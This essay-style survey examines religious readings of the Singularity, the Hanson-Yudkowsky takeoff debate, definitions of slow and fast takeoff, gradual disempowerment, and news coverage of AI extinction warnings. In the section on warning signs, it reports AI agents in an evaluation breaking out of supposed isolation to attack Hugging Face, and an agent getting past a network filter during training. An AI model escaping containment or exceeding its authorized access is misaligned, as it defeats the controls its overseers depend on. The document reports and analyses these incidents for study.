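Geraci chose Japan, where the indigenous tradition, Shinto, holds that sacred power can reside in rocks, rivers and manufactured objects as well as in people. Minoru Asada, a co-founder of the robot football competition RoboCup, told an interviewer that the Japanese see a mind in everything and so regard a robot as a friend or partner. When factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. Some spectators had prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura built for the 1928 celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, but he also said that no one could be sure a robot would ever become conscious.

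In these examples people welcome robots into the existing world without needing to escape into a machine, as Geraci's causal claim would predict. But Japan and the United States differ in far more than religion, and ceremonies and quotations can't isolate religion's effect. Geraci writes that the subject needs considerably more data. His comparison does show that advanced robotics can flourish without the apocalyptic story.

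### How far the promise spread

Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, recruited through robots.net and elsewhere, and found that 30% had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors. He gives no sample size, and hobbyists who answer a survey about such books may be unusually likely to have read one. The figure also doesn't show how many readers believed what the books claimed.

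Geraci's visit to Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, suggests that the books played little part in daily research. Many people at its Robotics Institute told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*. Quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci found more enthusiasm among AI researchers than among roboticists, and he also describes the ideas' spread to Congress and to the then-new Singularity University in California.

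In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineers' magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000, ran a special report on the Singularity. By Geraci's count, two contributors, Hanson and Vinge, argued for it. The science writer John Horgan and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejected all talk of it, and four others thought it enormously premature. Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) criticized the step from exponential growth to superintelligence, under a subheading that called the story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".

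Most of the contributors objected to the timetable but accepted much of the underlying theory. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor's introduction, reports that the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were all confident that a machine would one day be conscious. They were much less hopeful about mind uploading, especially in time to save anyone then alive. The editor relies partly on ridicule, dismissing Kurzweil's conclusion with "we all know it's wrong". His better argument is that scientists knew almost nothing about how the brain produces consciousness, so nobody could responsibly predict when a machine would reproduce it.

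Geraci reasonably takes the special report as a sign that engineers considered the Singularity worth debating. The report was largely hostile, however, so it is evidence of attention but not much of a guide to how many readers agreed.

### Does a religious form make a forecast false?

Horgan saw the Singularity's likeness to religious prophecy as a strong reason to reject it. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quotes his conclusion that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". The underlying argument is that every past prophecy of a transformed world has failed, so this one, which resembles them, will probably fail too. Geraci considers that argument in *Engineering Prophecies* but points out that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike earlier prophets, cite actual technical achievements as evidence for their forecasts.

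A forecast's resemblance to a religious apocalypse is weak evidence against it on its own, because a true forecast could resemble one too. People told stories of winged humans and of the blind regaining their sight long before there were aircraft or cataract operations. If engineers ever learn to prevent death, accurate predictions of that will have sounded like promises of eternal life.

The likeness to religious apocalypse gives a reason to discount the forecaster's enthusiasm. To take invented numbers, suppose a reader gives mind uploading a 10% chance of working, then learns that a well-informed engineer believes in it. If nine in ten such engineers would believe in uploading when it is possible, and one in ten when it isn't, the reader should move to 50%. If fear of death raises the second figure to six in ten, the reader should move only to about 14%. This discount applies only to the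 engineer's opinion, and any data the engineer supplies are as good as before.

The editor of *IEEE Spectrum* had this kind of motive in mind when he remarked that the predicted advances would come conveniently soon. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be about 97 in 2045. He ends his 2001 essay by advising readers to look after their health so that they live to see the Singularity.

Kurzweil's dated forecasts are a more direct test of his reliability than a comparison with Revelation. In 2001 he expected that by the end of the decade glasses and contact lenses would project images onto the retina and computers would disappear as distinct objects. He also expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. These forecasts did not come true. But he also predicted that computers would learn to read and to model what they had read during the 2010s,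 and language models now do something close to that. The main claim of *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about his 2005 book, doesn't involve religion either. The post accepts that people may have uploaded their brains a century from now, but considers this less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

The likeness to religion is more useful for explaining why a book appeals to readers. In The Guardian's *God in the Machine*, a writer recalls growing up in a Christian sect whose pastors kept announcing new dates for the Rapture, and later carrying a book by Kurzweil everywhere, like "a secret gospel". The writer eventually found it strange not to have been more sceptical. One memoir can't show how common this is, but it describes a reader who was drawn to the promise because it was familiar.

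### The religious reading since 2025

Comparisons with religion have become common again. In *AI apocalypse?*, Fauria (2025) reported for the Associated Press that language about technology was sounding increasingly religious. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) finds a "prophetic tone" in announcements of a new age of intelligence, and reads the repeated "we believe" in the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto as a creed. Some participants in the debate use religious terms deliberately. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, reports that Peter Thiel has warned of an antichrist who would bring global tyranny through regulation, and has named Yudkowsky as a candidate.

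In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) divides apocalyptic stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the trials include mass unemployment, and the rescuers are the researchers who align the superintelligence with human values. Thelot infers that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

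This doesn't follow. Thelot gives scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second as a secular example of the rescue stage. A warning about a real asteroid would fit much of the same template, and governments would still need to act on it. The template also groups together authors who disagree, since Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction with no paradise after it.

Other critics raise objections that don't depend on the likeness to religion. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI close to zero because he thinks computers can't care about anything or make real commitments. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, calls the Singularity a fusion of religion and love of technology, but he also points to evidence that intelligence and consciousness are biological phenomena, which a program could not simply carry from one material to another. If he is right, uploading a mind would not work.

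Kurzweil gave the best reply to the religious reading in 2001. He called the freeing of the mind "an essential spiritual quest", but insisted that such terms described the outcome he forecast and were not his reason for forecasting it. He wrote that the driving force was commercial. Each time his company made its speech recognition software slightly more intelligent, sales rose, and some competitors that fell behind went out of business. Companies under that pressure would build smarter machines even if none of their employees wanted to live forever.

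The reply works better for intelligent machines than for immortality, because sales of better speech recognition don't show whether a copied mind is the same person. It also leaves open who gets to be saved, a question Thelot takes from Christian accounts of judgment. Even if uploading worked as Kurzweil describes, somebody would have to decide who could have it and who would pay.

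## The gradualist view and its tone

Kurzweil thought commercial competition would push companies to build ever smarter machines. Gradualists mostly agree, but they see the same competition as a reason to expect no sudden break. Companies copy each other, customers take up new products at their own pace, and people usually see several mediocre versions of a machine before a good one. On this view, advanced AI could still transform the world, and some gradualists think it could do so disastrously.

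### Can one project pull far ahead?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself very fast. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and already deserved attention. They disagreed about whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

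Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its other tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have ever been so far ahead, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

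He also thought the growth required was implausibly large. He estimated that an AI would have to multiply its capability by more than 10²⁰ to go from insignificance to world domination. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, and rivals would be copying whatever leaked out. Hanson counted three earlier jumps in the growth of human capacities, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, and noted that each had spread its gains more evenly than the one before.

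Yudkowsky replied that none of those jumps involved a mind redesigning itself. Engineers improve computers, but the engineers' brains stay the same. He compared this to an investor who spends the interest on a bond and so receives the same sum every year. An AI that improved its own ability to make improvements would be like an investor who reinvests the interest, turning steady growth (dy/dt = m) into compound growth (dy/dt = m × y). He expected the process either to stall or to accelerate rapidly, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate to keep it at a moderate pace. He also argued that fairly small changes to a mind might bring enormous gains. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have brains a quarter the size of human brains, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person.

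Hanson granted that self-redesign would be new, but argued that dozens of new factors had come and gone with only three great jumps in growth, and that a loop between two factors always looks explosive if the author leaves out everything that slows it down. In 2011 he compared intelligence to the quality of New York City, which comes from thousands of little things. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a single machine whose design someone can get right. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's future depend more on such beliefs about how technology changes than on technical facts.

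So far, no project has pulled far ahead. In early September 2026, a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI were tied at the top of the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models. Hanson also expected capability to come mainly from knowledge and computing power, which describes today's language models fairly well. But the system he admired, Cyc, was built on hand-entered knowledge, while the successful models learned theirs from huge amounts of text. Yudkowsky can still argue that AI hasn't reached his threshold yet. His claim was about an AI capable of strong self-improvement, and a tie between less capable models doesn't test it.

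### The same question in two tones

Near the end of the 2008 debate, both men posted summaries of their positions within four days of each other. The two posts can be compared fairly directly on the five elements of tone.

| Element | Yudkowsky, 11 December 2008 | Hanson, 7 December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | "It is likely" that the rise would be fast "if it happens at all" | One project zooming ahead is "pretty hard to imagine" |
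| Deadline | No starting date; the rise might take a week or two years | A transition lasting several years, sometime in the next century |
| Stakes | "A single misstep could be fatal" | AIs that injure other people; a few developers taking most of the gains |
| Imagery | Cascades that "slam" over growth curves | Pit bulls and horses |
| Action demanded | Build an AI whose values provably survive its own redesigns | Make developers show that they can pay for any damage, perhaps through insurance |

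Hanson and Yudkowsky differ in substance on deadlines, stakes and demands. Hanson thinks insurers and courts can handle AI roughly as they handle dangerous dogs, while Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone. Both hedge, so they are closer in certainty than their reputations suggest. Their wording differs mostly in its imagery. Hanson's comparison of AI to a pit bull makes it seem like a familiar problem with a familiar remedy, which probably calms readers more than his hedges do.

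One of their quarrels was about wording. Hanson had written that Yudkowsky expected an AI to take over "within a few weeks". Yudkowsky objected that a week sounds short only to a human, and suggested "10¹⁵ sequential operations", about what a 2 GHz processor performs in a week. The two phrases describe the same span, but the first makes the forecast sound absurd, while the second makes the time seem ample. Hanson said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He was right that the large number proved nothing, since it measures the computing done in a week, not the amount a takeover would need. Yudkowsky later changed the substance of the claim by saying that two years would do just as well. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it.

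Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued over the phrase "total tech war", which Hanson applied to races for a decisive technology. He worried that such a war is a self-fulfilling prophecy that careless talk could start, since it exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. Yudkowsky protested that he would never have used such an inflammatory phrase and that he called the scenario "winner take all". Hanson answered that the two are the same if everything is at stake.

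Yudkowsky then set out three cases, which show when this kind of talk could matter:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if every project keeps its discoveries secret.
- Progress is steep enough that the leader dominates if the projects stop sharing, but not if they continue.
- Progress has cliffs, so that one discovery can hand somebody the world however much the projects have shared.

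Believing in a race can bring about its result only in the second case. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third. If he is right about AI, warlike language can't create the danger, though it might still affect who reaches it first. If AI belongs in the second case, writers who describe it as winner-take-all are helping to make it winner-take-all.

The 2011 debate at Jane Street, a trading firm, is slight evidence of how hearing both tones affects an audience. Beforehand, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, so 20 fewer people took a side. The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific", and Hanson thought contrarians usually win such votes. Still, the debate seems to have left more people undecided than it converted.

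### How slow is "slow"?

Much of the later argument has been about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports that Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

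Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. It would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes the same point in its textbook. Two people who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether to call it slow or alarmingly fast.

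The four-year doubling also has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because if output doubles in one year, it has also doubled over the four years ending with that year.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He thought somebody would therefore build a slightly worse AI first, and that it would already be powerful enough to change the economy. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, a post whose author expects a new kind of AI to arrive suddenly, extends the argument to systems unlike today's. The commenter argues that the new method would probably work first on an enormous cluster of computers, and that more than a year would then pass before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

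A takeoff can count as fast under Christiano's definition even if AI itself grows steadily. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%, total output grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and more than 400% in the fourth. The AI part grows at a constant rate, but no four-year doubling of total output finishes before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast by Christiano's test. An economist watching only total output would see nothing remarkable until the second or third year.

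### Brooks and "normal technology"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *IEEE Spectrum* that machines would one day be conscious, but he has long doubted that it will happen soon. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) describes mistakes he thinks forecasters make. One is to extend exponential curves without asking what keeps them going. The memory in a $400 iPod doubled almost every year until 2007, and at that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when expensive phones had 256. Another mistake is to assume that a system has the general competence of a person because it can do one of the same tasks. Someone who can label a photograph of people playing frisbee also knows what a frisbee is for, but an image-labelling program may not.

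Brooks also thinks forecasters borrow from films in which the world stays the same except for one astonishing machine. He expects people to meet many mildly troublesome machines before any truly malevolent ones, and to change both the machines and the world as they go. In January 2018 he made a testable prediction that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. His tone is hardly neutral, since the title of his essay calls the forecasters' mistakes sins.

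The most influential recent gradualists are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, divides its progress into invention, innovation and diffusion, and splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation:

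| Stage | What changes | Narayanan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Products and applications | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | What individual users do | People making simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | How people and organizations work | Extreme personalization of software |

Each stage has its own pace, so a breakthrough in the first can take decades to reach the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. They also note that factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. On this account, an AI's exam results measure progress in methods and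 are weak evidence of its economic effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on this slow pace. If people have time to adapt, governments should reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to many kinds of failure, rather than rely entirely on controlling one hypothetical machine. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard superintelligence, as writers usually describe it, as an incoherent idea. That claim is separate, because a reader could accept everything they write about hospitals and factories and still think that a machine might one day outperform people at nearly everything.

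The word "normal" sounds reassuring, but *AI as Normal Technology* applies it even to "transformative" technologies, including inventions that remade daily life. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, calls the label "bumper-sticker-worthy" and expects people to misread it. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) find the opposite fault in writing about AGI, which they describe as offering "sweeping visions" of a completely transformed society.

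*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an urgent reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular "primarily because people would like it to be true". That may be so, but readers' wishes aren't evidence against slow diffusion, just as Kurzweil's wish to live isn't evidence against uploading. A better criticism is that the thesis is hard to test. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two replied that these readers might not have understood it, since one model's quality has little bearing on diffusion. By the same reasoning, a brilliant model wouldn't refute their thesis, so the evidence has to come from what people and firms do with AI.

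### Slow change can end in disaster

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a possible catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of their future through a series of individually sensible decisions, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a machine plotting against them. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. A government that relies on income tax, for example, has to keep its workers productive and reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, that dependence weakens, and companies and officials who keep relying on people fall behind those who don't. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in the others, because firms that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected them.

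Speed and outcome are therefore separate questions:

| | Mostly good outcome | Disastrous outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | Good (1965), if the machine stays docile; Yudkowsky (1996) | Bostrom (2014), if nobody solves the control problem; Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) |
| Slow change | Kurzweil; Hanson; Brooks; Narayanan and Kapoor | Kulveit and colleagues (2025) |

The table is crude. Kurzweil is in the same cell as Narayanan and Kapoor because he expects smooth progress, although he expects it to end in immortality. Hanson is in the same cell because he expects many projects to advance together, but he thinks the whole economy might grow hundreds of times faster than it does now. Christiano's definition determines only the row, not the column.

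Slow change isn't necessarily easier to control, either. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that a slow takeoff gives people time to test weaker systems and win government support. But the outcome then depends on ordinary political and economic competition, and nobody can steer it. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar situation.

### AI that does AI research

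The first disagreement between gradualists and their opponents is over what happens when AI helps to build AI. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a scenario in which AI does 1% of the work of creating a new system, then 5%, then 50%, and finally all of it. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast at 50%, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Gradualists can point to the long period in which the remaining human work limits the speedup, and their opponents can point to the sharp acceleration as AI takes over the last of that work.

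Capabilities have grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time nearer four months. Epoch AI's broader index also began rising faster in 2024, but has since risen at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. A strong feedback loop should make progress keep accelerating, which that index doesn't yet show.

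The research speed-up itself is in dispute. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions from two projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

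A laboratory could settle much of this by randomly assigning comparable projects to teams with and without AI and asking outside experts to judge the results blind. Each team would need the same computing budget, because extra spending on chips could also speed up the work. The laboratory would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models to see whether the gain from AI grows.

### Bottlenecks in the world

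Here the recent evidence mostly favours the gradualists. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that AI use among American firms had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. This growth is quick for a new technology, but much slower than the growth in METR's measure.

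Software should have few of the barriers that slow hospitals, yet it shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. This suggests that releasing software still required work other than writing code, and that demand for new programs was limited.

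An advocate of sudden change can reply that these figures describe AI that still needs human help, and that a fully automated firm could avoid the delays. The example of the steadily growing AI sector also shows that total output might reveal little before a sudden change. Firms that have automated whole processes are therefore the best place to look. If their output and profits grow faster than those of similar firms, the bottlenecks are weakening. If regulators, suppliers and hesitant customers slow them as much as they slow other firms, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the part of the economy where their view should be hardest to defend.

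### Whether warning signs come in time

Gradualists expect weaker systems to fail first, in ways that people can learn from. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Developers can now fix a jailbreak in the next version, but in a fast takeoff they might have to fix them all before release. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that an AI's values while it is weak reveal little about its values once it is strong.

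There have now been warnings. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, according to Reuters, it shelved the public release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

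This supports the gradualists in one respect, since the agents failed visibly and the company changed its plans. The timing is less reassuring, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot.

Developers could test the gradualist expectation by publishing, before each new model, the failures they expect and the safeguards they think will hold. If their forecasts stay accurate as models improve, weaker systems are a useful guide to stronger ones. More frequent surprises would support Yudkowsky's view, although a run of good forecasts could never rule out the pattern breaking at some higher level of capability. The disaster that Kulveit and colleagues describe might produce no incident, so its warning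 signs would be figures such as the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of tax revenue that comes from them.

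## Whether alarming rhetoric drives news coverage

To find out whether alarming rhetoric drives news coverage, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the products, incidents and departures in the news at the same time. Coverage depends partly on whether there is an event to report. Newspapers report a break-in on the day someone discloses it, but they give less space to a slow fall in workers' share of national income because nothing happens on any particular day. Warnings about AI are similarly hard to cover because they describe something that hasn't happened yet, but an open letter or a resignation gives reporters an event.

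### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined the more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to judge whether each paragraph was really about AI and to rate its attitude to AI's future on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. The workers also ticked any hopes or fears the paragraph expressed from a list that included better healthcare and loss of control over powerful systems.

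Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the sample, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely linked to AI from 2010 to 2015.

The tripling rests on little data. The raters found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so a few articles could change a year's figure a great deal. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if one of the three raters ticked it. They tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, and found that a single vote was right 81% of the time. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the error rate for loss of control was similar, about 44 of the 231 mentions are false.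 False mentions would create a rising trend only if they were concentrated in later years, which might happen if recent articles expressed a general unease that one of the three raters mistook for fear of losing control.

Fast and Horvitz looked for the same trend on Reddit. They trained a program on their rated paragraphs and ran it on posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fear of losing control rose there too, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper. But Reddit users also read the news, so the comparison can't show who influenced whom.

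The dates don't fit a simple account in which urgent writing produces coverage. AI first appears in the newspaper's archive of article abstracts in 1977, twelve years after Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. Coverage reached its lowest level in 1995, two years after Vinge predicted the end of the human era. The steep rise began in late 2009, well before 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat.

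Fast and Horvitz don't know what caused the rise. They note that it followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California on AI's long-term future. Horvitz co-chaired the panel concerned, which may have made the story more memorable to him than to most readers. The rise began too early for the warnings of 2014 to have started it, but earlier alarm could have. A 2009 article in the newspaper had already described computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating whether to limit research. The 2014 warnings may also have influenced later coverage, since a 2015 article in the sample explained the dangers of AI through the worries of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

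### How much of the coverage is about extinction?

According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), AI coverage grew so much after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 that almost any subject connected with AI would have received more of it. Readers who noticed more stories about extinction in 2023 were therefore probably right, but extinction's share of AI coverage may not have grown. If a newspaper goes from 100 AI articles a month to 400 and the share about extinction stays at 5%, its extinction stories go from 5 to 20.

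*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is one of the largest counts of news articles that report negative effects of AI. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model picked out the articles that reported effects of AI, summarized any negative effects and sorted the summaries into categories. It found negative effects in 16,312 articles.

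| Category of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual abuse images, toxic messages | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

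The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several risks. The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of the whole sample. In about 16,100 articles, or 38% of the sample, the model found effects of AI but no negative ones. That is nearly fourteen times the number of articles about existential risk.

These figures are rough. Paywalls and dead links prevented Allaham and colleagues from downloading about three quarters of the articles they had selected, so paywalled newspapers are probably underrepresented. The model also put about 15% of a test set into plainly wrong categories. The researchers kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases marked by human coders. If it missed 30% of the existential cases, their true share would be about 10%, still far below the share for jobs, elections and discrimination. A single average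 over almost three years would also hide a brief surge after a famous warning, which is a larger problem for judging the effect of rhetoric.

The choice of categories also affects the answer. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries and puts extinction in a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category appeared in 20% of the American articles reporting negative effects, but it also includes chatbots with weak safeguards. In the paper's examples, left-leaning American outlets wrote about the weaknesses of existing systems, while right-leaning ones wrote about loss of control and the annihilation of humankind. The 27-country count also found existential risk more often in articles from right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in those from left-leaning ones (6.8%), though the difference was smaller.

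Smaller studies disagree about how favourable the coverage is:

- Nielsen (2024), in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them.
- The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on an analysis of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. It found their coverage more critical and nuanced than people had assumed.
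- *Media's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* found a "balanced portrayal" in 166 articles from three American newspapers between 2014 and 2023.

The samples cover different newspapers and years, which may explain some of the disagreement. Coverage can also be critical of AI without being about extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by the media researcher Dennis Nguyen in which 47% of AI articles explicitly addressed risks. The risks he identified were cybercrime, false information, surveillance and biased data.

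Bruinsma and colleagues studied Swedish opinion articles from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of those 74, and politicians wrote 14. The researchers classified each article by whether it emphasized short-term risks, long-term risks or no risks, and saw a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. This is surprising, because the period includes the best-known call to pause AI development, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who initiated it, sometimes appears as an expert in the Swedish media. Warnings about extinction may have provoked replies about more immediate harms, but 74 articles over almost 24 years are too few to establish that. Opinion pages also show what outsiders submit and editors accept, which may differ from what reporters cover.

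### The two statements of 2023

Newspapers ran headlines about extinction before either of the famous statements. On 26 January 2023 a British tabloid, the *Daily Star*, told readers that humans "could go extinct" when "evil" robots rose up. In February the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer later said it was one of the newspaper's most-read stories ever. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, call Roose's article a turning point in the coverage. Roose was reporting what a new product had done, and readers could use that product themselves.

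On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, released that month, for at least six months. The letter has most of the marks of an urgent tone. It describes an "out-of-control race" and asks whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Besides the six-month demand, it calls on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories won't stop.

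Bruinsma and colleagues write that much media attention has focused on long-term risks since this letter, citing *New York Times* articles by Ezra Klein and Yuval Noah Harari. Klein's appeared on 12 March, ten days before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. Harari's appeared two days after the letter, probably too soon to be a response. The letter did lead directly to another urgent piece, Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* on 29 March. Its title began "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough", and it asked governments to be willing to destroy rogue data centers from the air.

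The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with a single-sentence, 22-word statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer. The statement contains no deadline, probability or imagery. The *New York Times* headline, "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", combined the stakes with the signatories' standing.

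The two texts therefore differ sharply in tone, yet both received heavy coverage. If vivid wording were what mainly attracted reporters, the one-sentence statement should have received much less. Editors were probably more interested in the stakes and in who had signed, even though some signatories of the first letter were mainly worried about other things. But this comparison has only two cases, and the second benefited from the attention the first had attracted. Hinton's departure from Google earlier in May had also given reporters a reason to write about the danger.

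Editors sometimes added the urgent tone themselves. *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover of 12 June. In July *The Guardian* published five experts' accounts of how AI might destroy the world. It took its headline from the most vivid sentence in the five, in which Yudkowsky described everyone on Earth falling dead "in the same second".

Other journalists resisted the extinction statement. Popular Science quoted Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and listed exploited labor, stolen data and climate damage among AI's existing harms. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. Critics were thus able to raise present harms in the same article that covered the statement.

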